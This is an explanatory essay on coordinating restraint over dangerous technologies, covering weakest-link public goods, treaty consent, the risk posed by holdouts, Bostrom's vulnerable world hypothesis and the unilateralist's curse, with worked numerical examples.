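# International coordination of high-stakes technologies: when nearly every actor must comply, and when states must cede decision authority

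## What does it mean for safety to depend on every actor?

An infectious disease is eradicated only when every country is free of it. While it survives in one country, travellers can carry it back to any other, so no country can safely stop vaccinating.

International coordination on high-stakes technologies deals with dangers where safety depends, or appears to depend, on every actor. Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence could all do harm far beyond the state where the harm began. Proposals to contain them often start from the premise that nearly everyone able to do the dangerous thing must hold back. That premise leads easily to the argument that only an international body with binding powers can secure such restraint, and that governments must hand it some of their own decisions. Judging this argument requires some knowledge of how a shared benefit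 depends on many contributors, which is a question of economics, and of when a rule binds a state, which is a question of international law.

### How separate efforts combine

In economics, a public good is a benefit that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be prevented from using. The economist Scott Barrett gives the example of star-gazing in the opening chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). One person's enjoyment of a meteor shower takes nothing from another's, and reducing light pollution improves the view for everyone nearby. The same properties make public goods hard to supply. If people benefit equally whether or not they contribute, each has a reason to leave contributing to others, which economists call free-riding. Within a country, the state overcomes free-riding with taxes and regulation.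 No world government exists to do the same to countries, and even the United Nations cannot tax them.

The damage free-riding does depends on how separate efforts combine. Economists traditionally assumed that contributions add up, until Jack Hirshleifer set out other possibilities in a 1983 paper. Under one of these, the weakest-link rule, the lowest effort determines the outcome. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a short correction to that paper, gives the rule as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is member i's contribution and X is the amount everyone gets. Disease eradication is the standard example. Under the best-shot rule, the largest single effort determines the outcome. For example, researchers in the United States developed the polio vaccines for American needs, and the whole world now uses them. Greenhouse gas cuts follow the summation rule, since only the total matters.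 *Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) uses such distinctions to explain why governments supply some global public goods and neglect others.

A small example shows how far the rules diverge. Five countries make efforts of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 1.

| Rule | What the world gets | If the fifth country goes from 1 to 2 | If one of the others goes from 10 to 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest effort decides (weakest link) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
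| Efforts add up (summation) | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Best single effort decides (best shot) | 10 | 10 | 11 |

If the fifth country stopped altogether, the world would get nothing under the weakest-link rule, 40 under summation and still 10 under best shot. Small states therefore have little effect on some problems but can determine the outcome of others. Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, observes that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little greenhouse gas to affect the climate significantly. But a reservoir of polio in either country would prevent global eradication.

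In theory, countries have less reason to free-ride when a shared good depends on everyone than when their efforts add up. Suppose that a unit of effort costs a country 1, and that a unit of the good is worth 0.5 to each of the five. If efforts add up, an extra unit from one country creates benefits of 2.5, but that country gets back only 0.5, so it holds back and the group loses. If the lowest effort sets the level of the good (the weakest-link rule) and all five countries are level, one more unit of the good takes one more unit of effort from each of them. A country then gains from the joint step exactly when the group does. At a value of 0.5, the step would leave every country 0.5 worse off. At a value of 2, every country would gain 1, and none could do better by lagging. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, ran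 experiments with a sequential design, which strongly confirmed that free-riding is least under the weakest-link rule and greatest under the best-shot rule, where the highest effort sets the level.

That alignment of interests holds only when the countries are alike. Suppose each unit of the good is worth 2 to four of them and 0.5 to the fifth. The fifth now loses by matching the others, and each unit it refuses to supply denies the group benefits of 8.5 for a total cost of 5. The other four could pay it a little over 0.5 per unit to take part, and such side payments are a common remedy where countries differ strongly. Without them, one indifferent country sets the level for all. Drug resistance is a real example of the problem. A resistant strain that develops in one country can spread to every other, and Barrett judged in 2006 that governments were doing very little about resistance, although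 the means to stop it already existed.

### Restraint as a weakest-link problem

Nearly the same arithmetic applies when actors must hold back from a dangerous act. If each actor scores 1 for refraining and 0 for going ahead, and one act is enough to do the damage, the world's safety equals the lowest score. Ninety-nine cautious laboratories cannot make up for the hundredth that releases a pathogen. Even a well-meaning laboratory could do this by misjudging the risk, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

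Barrett nonetheless kept restraint apart from the weakest-link goods, and there are good reasons to do so. The table in his book, reprinted by AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, has a separate column for "mutual restraint". Its examples include the non-use of nuclear weapons, non-proliferation and bans on nuclear testing.

The most important difference between weakest-link goods, such as disease eradication, and mutual restraint is what the last actor stands to gain. Once every other country has eliminated a disease, the last one usually has a strong reason to finish, because it can then stop vaccinating too. With a weapon or a profitable technology, the last actor may have the strongest reason to go ahead, because it would have no rivals. Consistent with this, Barrett's table shows that enforcement is always a challenge for mutual restraint, whereas some weakest-link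 goods need only coordination.

The list of actors also differs. Eradication involves every country where the disease can live, however poor, while restraint involves only capable actors, meaning the states, companies or laboratories that could carry out the act. A government with no nuclear programme and no prospect of one adds little to anyone's safety by promising not to build a bomb. "Every actor" may therefore mean nearly two hundred states or a handful of firms, and the number can grow as a technology becomes cheaper. From here on, "holdout" means a capable actor that stays outside an agreement or breaks it.

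Some breaches destroy only part of the safety that compliance provides. One more nuclear-armed state makes the world more dangerous, for example, but restraint by the others still has value. The weakest-link comparison is exact only where a single act would do all the harm.

A single technology can also pose several of these problems at once, so it is more useful to ask which act must not happen than which technology is dangerous. AI Impacts applied Barrett's scheme to superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, assuming that governments lead its development. It classed the danger that one government captures the benefits as a matter of mutual restraint. It classed the technical problem of keeping such a system under control, taken in isolation, as a best-shot good, because one country's solution could serve everyone.

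Anomaly objects to Barrett's treatment of bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as global public goods, because many people have no informed opinion about these practices and the case against them rests partly on a moral view. A ban is a public good only if people broadly want the result. When actors capable of an act sincerely dispute that it is dangerous, one that goes ahead does not see itself as free-riding, and the economics above describes its position poorly.

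### Why treaties bind only the states that accept them

Unlike domestic law, which applies to citizens whether or not they agreed to it, most international law binds only states that consent to it. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the ground rules for other treaties, defines ratification as an act by which a state establishes its consent to a treaty's obligations. A state that has consented is a party once the treaty is in force for it, and any state that is not a party is a "third State". Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third State without its consent (United Nations, 1980). If all governments but one agree by treaty to ban an act, the treaty places no legal duty on the one that declined.

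*Against Consent* (Guzman, 2011) argues that the usual justifications for this rule are weaker than most international lawyers suppose. One justification is that international law has almost no coercive enforcement, so states may ignore a rule they never accepted. But consent is a poor predictor of later conduct. Developing countries accepted the World Trade Organization's intellectual property rules as a condition of membership, and compliance has been a major issue since. Another justification is that consent makes rules legitimate, but Guzman replies that hardly anyone thinks a national parliament should need unanimity. The strongest justification is that consent protects states, because a government can refuse rules that would harm it.

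This protection can also block beneficial rules. Suppose that tougher pollution controls would cost an upstream state 5 and benefit its downstream neighbour by 8. Together they would gain 3, but the upstream state will refuse unless the neighbour pays it at least 5. Guzman calls this the consent problem. A rule must leave every state no worse off, which rules out many that would benefit states as a whole. Compensation can make some of these rules acceptable, but bargaining gets harder as the number of parties rises. Barrett is less willing to give up the principle of consent. In his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, he agrees that international law is weak because of sovereignty, but he doubts that the world would be better off without sovereignty, because peoples want different things and a world government would inevitably favour some over others.

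The consent rule has exceptions. Customary law, which grows out of the general practice of states and a sense of legal duty, can bind a state that never accepted it, unless the state objected openly and consistently while the custom was forming. A few norms, such as the prohibitions of slavery and genocide, bind even states that object. The United Nations Security Council can impose duties on all member states, though only to maintain international peace and security. Guzman thinks these exceptions weaken the consent rule only slightly. Krisch (2014), in *The Decay of Consent*, looked for a larger shift in antitrust, climate change and terrorism financing. He found that the law itself remains largely consensual, but that informal and unilateral forms of governance, which rely less on consent, are increasingly displacing it.

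Because states must consent, an agreement can fail at more than one point. It can fail on participation, as when the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, or on compliance, as when a party ratifies and then exceeds its limits. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*, drawing on a survey by Hovi and colleagues, adds a stage between the two: countries need reasons to ratify a demanding commitment, to remain in the treaty and to comply with it.

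An agreement can pass all of these tests and still protect nobody if its terms require too little. When SARS, a severe respiratory disease, broke out in China, the International Health Regulations required China and other member states to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. The Chinese authorities kept the outbreak secret without breaking the regulations, and within weeks the disease had spread around the world. High participation and compliance are therefore weak evidence of safety unless we know what the agreement requires.

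States can also change who decides what they must do. Pooling means that states decide together by a vote in which no single state has a veto, the power to block a decision. The European Union's member governments do this on many subjects. Delegation means giving a decision or task to a separate body, such as a secretariat, an inspectorate or a court. The Security Council mixes these arrangements. A substantive resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. States without a seat must carry out the Council's decisions without having a vote.

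### Three separate claims

The argument that shared danger requires international authority contains three claims: nearly every capable actor must comply, compliance requires a binding institution, and states must give up the authority to decide. Each claim can be true even if the next one is false.

Near-total compliance is possible without a binding institution. Traffic is safe only if everyone keeps to the same side of the road, and countries that share a land border nearly always drive on the same side. Barrett points out that they need no agreement to do so. Gibraltar switched sides in 1929 to reduce accidents in its traffic with Spain, and Sweden switched in 1967, each because conforming was in its own interest. Barrett thought that smallpox eradication, a true weakest-link good, gave countries similar incentives, although some poor countries lacked the means to act on them.

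Where such incentives are missing, states may need a binding agreement, but they can still keep the authority to decide. Barrett imagines the United States and Canada each choosing whether to cut their pollution of the Great Lakes. Both would rather both cut than neither, but each would most like the other to cut alone. A treaty can remove this temptation if it takes effect only when both ratify and requires each to cut only as long as the other does. If one country cheats, the other resumes polluting. The treaty creates legal duties, but each government still decides for itself, because it knows the exact terms before accepting them and is free to refuse.

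States cede decision authority when they accept in advance that a group or body may decide a matter against their own judgment. This can help them reach decisions, which is a separate problem from getting them to comply. In 2009 the European Union's Treaty of Lisbon extended voting by qualified majority, a form of supermajority, to more subjects. According to Guzman, its supporters argued that ten new members had made unanimity too demanding. Reaching agreement would have been difficult even if every member carried out whatever it had agreed. Anyone arguing for ceding authority over a dangerous technology must likewise identify a rule that states need but would not adopt, or would adopt too late, if each could refuse. Ceding authority still does not ensure compliance. The Security Council, for example, can bind every member of the United Nations, but it has no enforcement arm and relies on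 individual states to act.

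## How much risk remains if a few actors refuse?

Whether nearly every capable actor must comply depends on how many holdouts remain and how likely each one is to cause the harm. If each of n holdouts independently has a probability p of causing the harm on its own over some period, then each refrains with probability 1 − p, and all n refrain with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one causes the harm is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

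| Holdouts left | Risk if each acts with probability 0.5 | Risk if each acts with probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 9.6% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 75% | 2% |
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

If each holdout has a 50% chance of acting, bringing five of the ten into an agreement lowers the risk by only 3 percentage points, whereas bringing in the last two lowers it by 75. If each has a 1% chance of acting, going from ten holdouts to five roughly halves the risk, and bringing in the last holdout lowers it only slightly more than bringing in the first. So when there are few holdouts, near-total compliance is necessary only if each of them is likely to act.

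Many holdouts can make harm nearly certain even if each one is unlikely to cause it. A thousand holdouts with a 1% chance each leave a risk above 99.9%, and persuading half of them to stop lowers it only to 99.3%. The useful quantity is the expected number of harmful acts, n × p, where n is the number of holdouts and p is the chance that each causes harm. When n × p is well below one, the risk falls roughly in proportion to the number of holdouts. When it is well above one, harm stays nearly certain until most of them have stopped.

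The risk also accumulates over time. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applied the same formula year by year to technologies that could end civilisation. If E actors each have an annual probability P of using such a technology, civilisation survives y years with probability (1 − P)^(E·y), and its median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years. A single holdout with a 1% chance per year of using the technology has a 50% chance of doing so within 69 years.

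### What the formula leaves out

In practice, some actors are more likely to act than others, and the most eager have the most reason to stay outside an agreement. Suppose that, of twenty capable actors, eighteen each have a 1% chance of acting and two each have a 50% chance. With no agreement, the risk that at least one acts is 79%. If only the eighteen cautious actors sign, participation reaches 90% but the risk falls only to 75%. If only the two eager actors sign, participation is 10% but the risk falls to 16.5%. The number of signatories is therefore a poor guide to safety unless we know who refused.

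Holdouts may also share mistakes or motives. If ten laboratories all rely on one flawed safety analysis, they will tend to go wrong together. In the extreme case, either all ten act or none does, so the total risk equals the risk from a single laboratory, p. If p is 50%, the total is 50% instead of the 99.9% it would be if they acted independently, and if p is 1%, it is 1% instead of 9.6%. The total risk is lower, but partial compliance doesn't reduce it, even if nine of the ten laboratories stop.

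The probability p can change as others stop. Suppose ten companies each have a 1% chance of launching a dangerous product. If nine agree not to launch, and the tenth becomes 20% likely to launch because it now has the market to itself, the chance of a launch rises from 9.6% to 20%. But where actors go ahead out of fear of each other, one actor's restraint makes the others less likely to proceed. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) imagines that the builders of the first atomic bomb had calculated a 1% chance that testing it would ignite the atmosphere, and that they needed ten more years to be sure. They would have wanted to wait, but might have tested anyway for fear that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. A reliable German commitment to stop would have removed much of that pressure. Bostrom sees a similar danger in a race to build superintelligence.

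Restrictions can also move an activity instead of ending it. Suppose ten laboratories in ten countries each have a 1% chance of releasing a pathogen, and five countries impose strict rules. If the laboratories in those five countries close, the chance of at least one release falls from 9.6% to 4.9%. If they move to the other five countries and work as before, it stays at 9.6%. If weaker supervision there doubles the risk from each laboratory that moved, it rises to 14%. Bostrom compares a state that refuses to guard against a catastrophic biotechnology, even one that refuses out of respect for privacy and otherwise governs well, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. How much activity moves will depend on the technology, since a small laboratory can relocate far more easily than a uranium enrichment plant.

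### Counting the capable actors

Some dangerous acts are possible for far fewer actors than there are states. Bostrom counts nine states with nuclear weapons. Sotos estimates that about two actors, the leaders of the United States and Russia, could end civilisation. He counts only actors who could both obtain a weapon and deliver it on the necessary scale, so widespread knowledge of bomb designs does not raise his estimate.

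A state can also contain more than one capable actor. Bostrom notes that during the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the coup leaders held all three of the Soviet Union's "nuclear briefcases". A government that signs an agreement removes a holdout only if it controls the people in its territory who could carry out the act. States without the capability still matter if they might host the activity or acquire the technology later.

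As costs fall, the number of capable actors grows. In testimony to the US Congress, the biologist Kevin Esvelt (2021) said that, as far as anyone knew, no actor yet had access to a credible pandemic-class weapon, but that thousands were likely to acquire one soon. A year later, he wrote in *Delay, Detect, Defend* that on current trends tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to cause new pandemics single-handedly within a decade. These are forecasts, and the number of skilled people is only a rough guide to how many could cause a pandemic. Sotos found almost 180,000 people who had each published at least five articles on genetic techniques over eight years, but he accepted that far fewer were engineering organisms. In his model, a median survival time of 600 years falls to about 190 if the number of capable actors grows by 1% a year.

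Sometimes an earlier step involves fewer people. Esvelt told Congress that acquiring a pandemic weapon requires knowing of a virus that would cause a pandemic and obtaining an infectious sample. He therefore wanted to minimise both the number of known pandemic viruses and the number of people able to acquire them. If the groups that search for such viruses held back, it would matter less whether thousands of other people did.

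### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall in global GDP of more than half lasting over a decade.

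The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. First, states cannot watch people closely enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible. Second, the world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, particularly when vital security interests are at stake. Third, actors' motives vary widely. Many pursue money, power or status, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

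Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability, and the need for total compliance differs between them:

- **Type 1: destruction becomes too easy.** In his "easy nukes" example, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Hardly anyone wants to, but so many people could that attacks become nearly certain. In the formula, p is tiny and n is enormous.
- **Type 2a: powerful actors have strong reasons to cause destruction.** In "safe first strike", a nuclear power that attacks first can escape retaliation, so each side fears waiting. Here n may be two and p is high.
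- **Type 2b: many small harms add up.** Bostrom imagines global warming several times worse than the real problem. No single emitter can cause the disaster, so a few holdouts do not decide the outcome.
- **Type 0: a technology has a hidden danger.** A physics experiment might unexpectedly destroy the planet, for example. Even well-coordinated actors would go ahead, because they would wrongly expect the benefits to exceed the costs. Full participation in an agreement would not help unless it made them more cautious.

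Bostrom sees limited promise in restricting technology or changing people's motives. He thinks stopping all technological development would be close to impossible and disastrous in itself, though he favours slowing particularly dangerous lines of research. He estimates that changing enough people's motives to halve the apocalyptic residual might cut type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a future weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could vary by several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of attackers helps only if the number needed falls between the old total and the new one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 5% to 10% of a range spanning three to six orders of magnitude.

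This leaves two remedies. The first is extremely effective preventive policing within states. Bostrom's example is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officers intervene when someone seems to be preparing an attack. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world GDP in total. The second is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when they have powerful reasons to refuse. Either an international institution or a single dominant superpower might provide it.

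Policing alone could deal with some type-1 dangers, but the conflict between states in "safe first strike" calls for global governance. The world might need both if one release of a pathogen could kill billions, because a single state that failed to police its population would endanger everyone. Bostrom also doubts that governments could wait for clear evidence of a danger, since systems for policing and governance take years to build and a dangerous discovery could spread within days.

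His conclusion is conditional, however, because he treats the hypothesis as an open question. He also does not judge whether the benefits of these remedies would outweigh their drawbacks, including the risk of a worldwide despotism.

### Objections to the hypothesis

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Even a small proportion can be dangerous when everyone has the means, since one in a million of the world's eight billion people is 8,000. But if only 30,000 people have the necessary skill, and they are no more destructive than anyone else, the chance that even one of them wants to cause a catastrophe is about 3%. The chance could be higher because destructive people may seek out the skill. Bostrom points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear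 and biological weapons.

The essay also questions whether we must assume that technological development will continue. Ćirković makes a related proposal in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. He wants researchers to map possible technologies and the links between them, instead of treating inventions as random draws from an urn, so that governments can identify dangerous branches in advance. A good map might allow a narrow agreement among the few actors close to a dangerous discovery. He acknowledges that a critic might think the task too complex. He replies that experts have often wrongly declared things impossible, but this does not show that the mapping is feasible.

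Ćirković also denies that the apocalyptic residual is a fixed group. He argues that totalitarianism radicalises people, so intrusive policing could create some of the attackers it is supposed to stop. In the formula, surveillance would block some attempts but raise p among the people being watched. The mechanism is plausible, but his main illustration, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after the Cultural Revolution, does not indicate how large the effect would be.

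The political scientists Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object that Bostrom's argument treats security as an obvious good. They fear that emergency measures in humanity's name could serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". Even if the technological danger is real, a state may therefore have reasons other than indifference to refuse an agreement, especially if it expects a rival to run the system.

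In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) describes a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis" that capabilities making the end of civilisation nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely to appear, even without stronger policing or global governance. He takes both possibilities seriously. To show how a danger could stay hidden, he imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen fire, but once they understood the chemistry, one of them could start a blaze that consumed everything in its path. Nielsen also stresses that danger depends on circumstances as well as physical laws. For example, whether a pathogen causes a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems can already respond to it.

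### Limited damage and working defences

The formula stops at the first harmful act, but many such acts would leave most of the world intact. Bostrom contrasts two cases in which five semi-skilled people need a year to build a weapon. If the weapon is a small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, and the world might not count as vulnerable in his sense. If it is a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release, he expects civilisation to collapse within a few years.

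Attacks that each kill only part of the population can still cause it to collapse. Sotos reports an earlier model by Cooper (2013) of a population of ten billion, growing at 2% a year, in which each person has a one-in-ten-million annual chance of releasing an agent that kills half the population. In the model, humanity lasts 8,000 years on average before extinction. But the starting figures imply about a thousand attacks a year, so the population would collapse almost at once. Humanity survives long after that because a smaller population contains fewer attackers. With 100,000 people left, an attack would come about once a century, and the population could recover in between.

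Some harms build up gradually, so extra effort by one actor partly makes up for another's neglect. *Introductions of Invasive Species* (Burnett 2006) models prevention as a "weaker link" good, in which effort beyond that of the least active actor still helps, but by less and less.

Other harms begin only when a total crosses a threshold, and one holdout may then be unable to wreck an agreement. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, analyses a game with six players who have €40 each. Unless they contribute €120 in total, each has a 90% chance of losing its remaining money. If all six sign a treaty and pay €20, each keeps €20. If one withdraws, the other five do best to pay €84 in total, which leaves them with €23.20 each and the fund €36 short. The outsider does as well by paying the €36 as by paying nothing, since its expected payoff is €4 either way. That is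 less than the €20 it would keep under the treaty, so nobody gains by leaving. When ten groups of students played a version of this game without a treaty or any communication, only half avoided the loss. Barrett finds that coordination normally collapses when players are uncertain where the threshold lies, because each contribution then shifts the odds only slightly and the usual temptation to free-ride returns.

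Defences can also remove the need for near-total compliance. Ten holdouts that each have a 50% chance of acting leave a risk of 99.9%. If a defence independently stops 90% of attempts, the risk falls to 40%, and if it stops 99%, to about 5%. Sotos gives reasons to doubt that defences against engineered diseases will soon be this good. Different attacks may need different defences. Unless people are already vaccinated, authorities must also detect the attack, develop and test a remedy, and deliver perhaps billions of doses before the disease takes hold. Nielsen adds that protective technologies are often public goods, which markets undersupply.

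### When delay is worth having

An agreement that cannot prevent a harm forever may still postpone it. In Sotos's formula, halving the number of capable actors doubles the median survival time, whatever each actor's annual chance of causing the harm. If that chance is 1%, the median is about 7 years with ten holdouts and about 14 with five. If it is 50%, cutting the holdouts from ten to five extends the median only from about five weeks to ten.

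The value of the extra time depends on what happens during it. Suppose a complete defence will take ten years to build, and each holdout has a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster. The chance of disaster before the defence is ready is then 63% with ten holdouts, 39% with five and just under 10% with one. The agreement must also restrain the actors closest to the dangerous capability, since holding back those far behind gains no time. If the holdouts use the period to catch up, or the technology becomes much cheaper, the number of capable actors may grow faster than the defence.

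Bostrom thinks the early years of a dangerous technology offer a particular opportunity to reduce its risk. If using it at first requires specialised equipment, the only people able to do so might be biologists working in one type of laboratory. Screening applicants to those laboratories more closely could then reduce the risk substantially, and governments could use the time to prepare for wider access. If destruction permanently keeps its advantage over defence, delay only postpones the disaster, although Bostrom notes that many people would still prefer it to come later.

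## Why do risky projects go ahead when most who could launch them object?

If any one of several actors can launch a project, it may go ahead even though nearly all of them oppose it. The actor that launches it may mistakenly expect a harmful project to benefit everyone, or may correctly expect to gain while others lose. Anyone hoping to stop the project needs to know which is true, because better information can correct the actor's mistake but may not deter an actor that stands to gain.

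### When the most optimistic actor decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth estimates that the benefits exceed the harms and goes ahead. This can happen even if all twenty want what is best for everyone. The unilateralist's curse is that the more actors are able to launch a harmful project, the more likely it is that at least one will mistake it for a good one.

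In the model, a project has a true value to the world, V\*, which nobody knows. Each of N actors estimates this value, and each estimate equals V\* plus an independent random error that is as likely to be positive as negative. An actor launches the project if its own estimate is above zero, and the project goes ahead if at least one actor launches it.

Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no greater than x. An actor mistakes a harmful project for a good one with probability p = 1 − F(−V\*), and the chance that at least one of N actors does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. This is the same formula as for the risk from several holdouts, except that p now depends on how harmful the project is and how accurately the actors can judge it.

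Suppose V\* is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An actor approves the project only if its error exceeds 1, which happens 15.9% of the time. With five actors, all five reject it 42.2% of the time (0.841⁵), so the project goes ahead 57.8% of the time. The table gives the chance that someone launches a harmful project for other numbers of actors and other degrees of harm.

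| Actors able to launch | True value −0.5 | True value −1 | True value −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 52.2% | 29.2% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 57.8% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 97.5% | 82.2% | 20.6% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 96.8% | 36.9% |

Each actor is less likely to approve a very harmful project, but with enough actors, the chance that at least one approves it can still be high. Halving the standard deviation of the actors' errors reduces this chance as much as doubling the harm would. For five actors and a true value of −1, it falls from 57.8% to 10.9%.

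Nobody in the model is selfish, reckless or biased towards action. The average estimate is accurate and becomes more reliable as the group grows, but whether the project goes ahead depends on the highest estimate, which becomes less reliable. The highest estimate exceeds the true value by about 1.2 on average with five actors and about 1.9 with twenty. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

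If the project is good, having many possible launchers does no harm. A single actor would wrongly reject 15.9% of projects with a true value of +1, but five actors would all reject only about one in 10,000 of them.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859, expecting them to do little harm and provide some hunting. Australia then had virtually no wild rabbits, although many other people could have introduced them. Austin's rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

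Other cases are harder to judge. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept it secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, believed this secrecy let a small elite control nuclear policy, so they pieced together the mechanism and published it. They accepted that this might help other countries build the bomb, but thought the public benefit outweighed that risk. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether they were wrong.

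### When one actor can block a good project

The opposite problem arises when a project needs everyone's approval, because one overly pessimistic actor can then stop it. Suppose that five actors must all approve a project with a true value of +1. Each wrongly thinks it harmful 15.9% of the time, so at least one blocks it 57.8% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. Their examples include UN Security Council vetoes and treaties that take effect only once every signatory has ratified them. Some vetoes reflect national interests, but others may reflect an honest judgement that a resolution would do harm. In 2011, for example, the United States vetoed a draft resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that it would impede peace talks.

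Requiring unanimous approval therefore replaces one kind of error with another. Five actors who must all agree would almost never launch a project with a value of −1, but they would reject most projects with a value of +1. If any one of them could act alone, they would launch nearly all of the good projects and most of the bad ones. A majority vote would cut both error rates to about 3%, if everyone kept to the result.

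### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" for actors who want to serve the common good and who could each launch or block a project regardless of what the others think. Under this principle, each actor should become less willing to act alone, by enough to offset the curse. The paper describes three ways to do this: sharing information, adjusting one's own beliefs, and deferring to the group.

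If the actors share everything they know, they can act on their best joint estimate. When five of them average their estimates of a project with a value of −1, the chance of wrongly launching it falls from 57.8% to 1.3%. But the actors may not know who the others are, and sharing the information may itself be dangerous. A scientist who has accidentally made a more transmissible virus cannot safely consult everyone else who might be able to make it. People also often still disagree after seeing the same facts.

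An actor can adjust its beliefs without talking to anyone. Its decision to launch changes the outcome only if nobody else launches, so it should estimate the project's value assuming that every other actor has looked at it and declined. It should therefore launch only if its initial estimate is well above zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the true values of projects are themselves normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four.

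With four actors and a threshold of 1, the chance of launching a project with a value of −1 falls from about 50% to 9%. The chance of launching a project with a value of +1 also falls, from almost 100% to 94%. To find the threshold, each actor must know roughly how many others there are, how accurate their estimates are and how good such projects usually are. Each must also trust the others to apply the same rule. Bostrom and colleagues accept that this will often be unworkable, because people can only roughly approximate ideal reasoners and the value of a real project is seldom a single number.

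Actors can also keep their own opinion of a project but let the group decide whether it goes ahead. They might follow existing laws or customs, hold a vote, or act only if they believe that most of those able to launch the project would approve. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest of five people decide, would reduce the risk of launching a project with a value of −1 to 15.9%, the same as if only one person could launch it. Bostrom and colleagues do not recommend this rule, which would not protect against the tallest person's biases and would be unlikely to be accepted.

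### Would careful reasoning be enough?

The high risks in the table depend on actors following their own estimates without considering why nobody else has acted. An online essay, *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, uses a result from the theory of jury voting to show that rational actors would not behave this way. Suppose that three scientists independently judge whether publishing a paper would do good or harm, that the two are equally likely beforehand, and that each scientist is right 75% of the time. If each publishes whenever their own opinion is favourable, one scientist's decision matters only when the other two have stayed silent, so both must have had unfavourable opinions. With one favourable opinion against two unfavourable ones, the chance that the paper would do good is only 25%, so the scientist should stay silent too.

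But if all three reason like this, nobody ever publishes, so the others' silence is no evidence of what they think. A scientist with a favourable opinion then has reason to publish. The essay's solution is for each such scientist to decide at random whether to publish. The choice must be random because their opinions are simply favourable or unfavourable, so they cannot wait for an especially high estimate.

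With fifteen scientists, each should publish a paper they favour about 15% of the time. Someone then publishes a harmful paper about 43% of the time, compared with almost 99% if they all follow their own opinions, and a good paper goes unpublished about 18% of the time. If good and harmful papers are equally common, the group is wrong 30% of the time, which is worse than letting one scientist decide for everyone (25%). Careful reasoning therefore helps, but it is a poor substitute for coordination. According to the essay, a majority vote would do far better.

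Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, tested how people decide in such situations in eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, and members of the public played economic games. In each case, everyone who could impose an event on the group had the same goal but different information about whether the event would further it.

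In *Unilateralist*, Baldava's computer simulation of one of the games, a prize lies in one of two boxes. The group opens box A unless at least one member chooses box B, in which case the whole group must open B. Each member receives a private clue pointing to one of the boxes and learns how likely the clue is to be right, from 51% to 100%. A 60% clue in favour of B would be good enough for someone playing alone, but not for a member of a large group, because that member's choice matters only if nobody else has found a strong enough reason to choose B.

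Lewis and colleagues found that people often imposed an event when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. People also sometimes declined to impose an event that looked desirable, because they did not want sole responsibility if it turned out unexpectedly badly. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted alone too often. Aversion to responsibility reduced this problem when only a few people could impose the event and they knew that the stakes were high.

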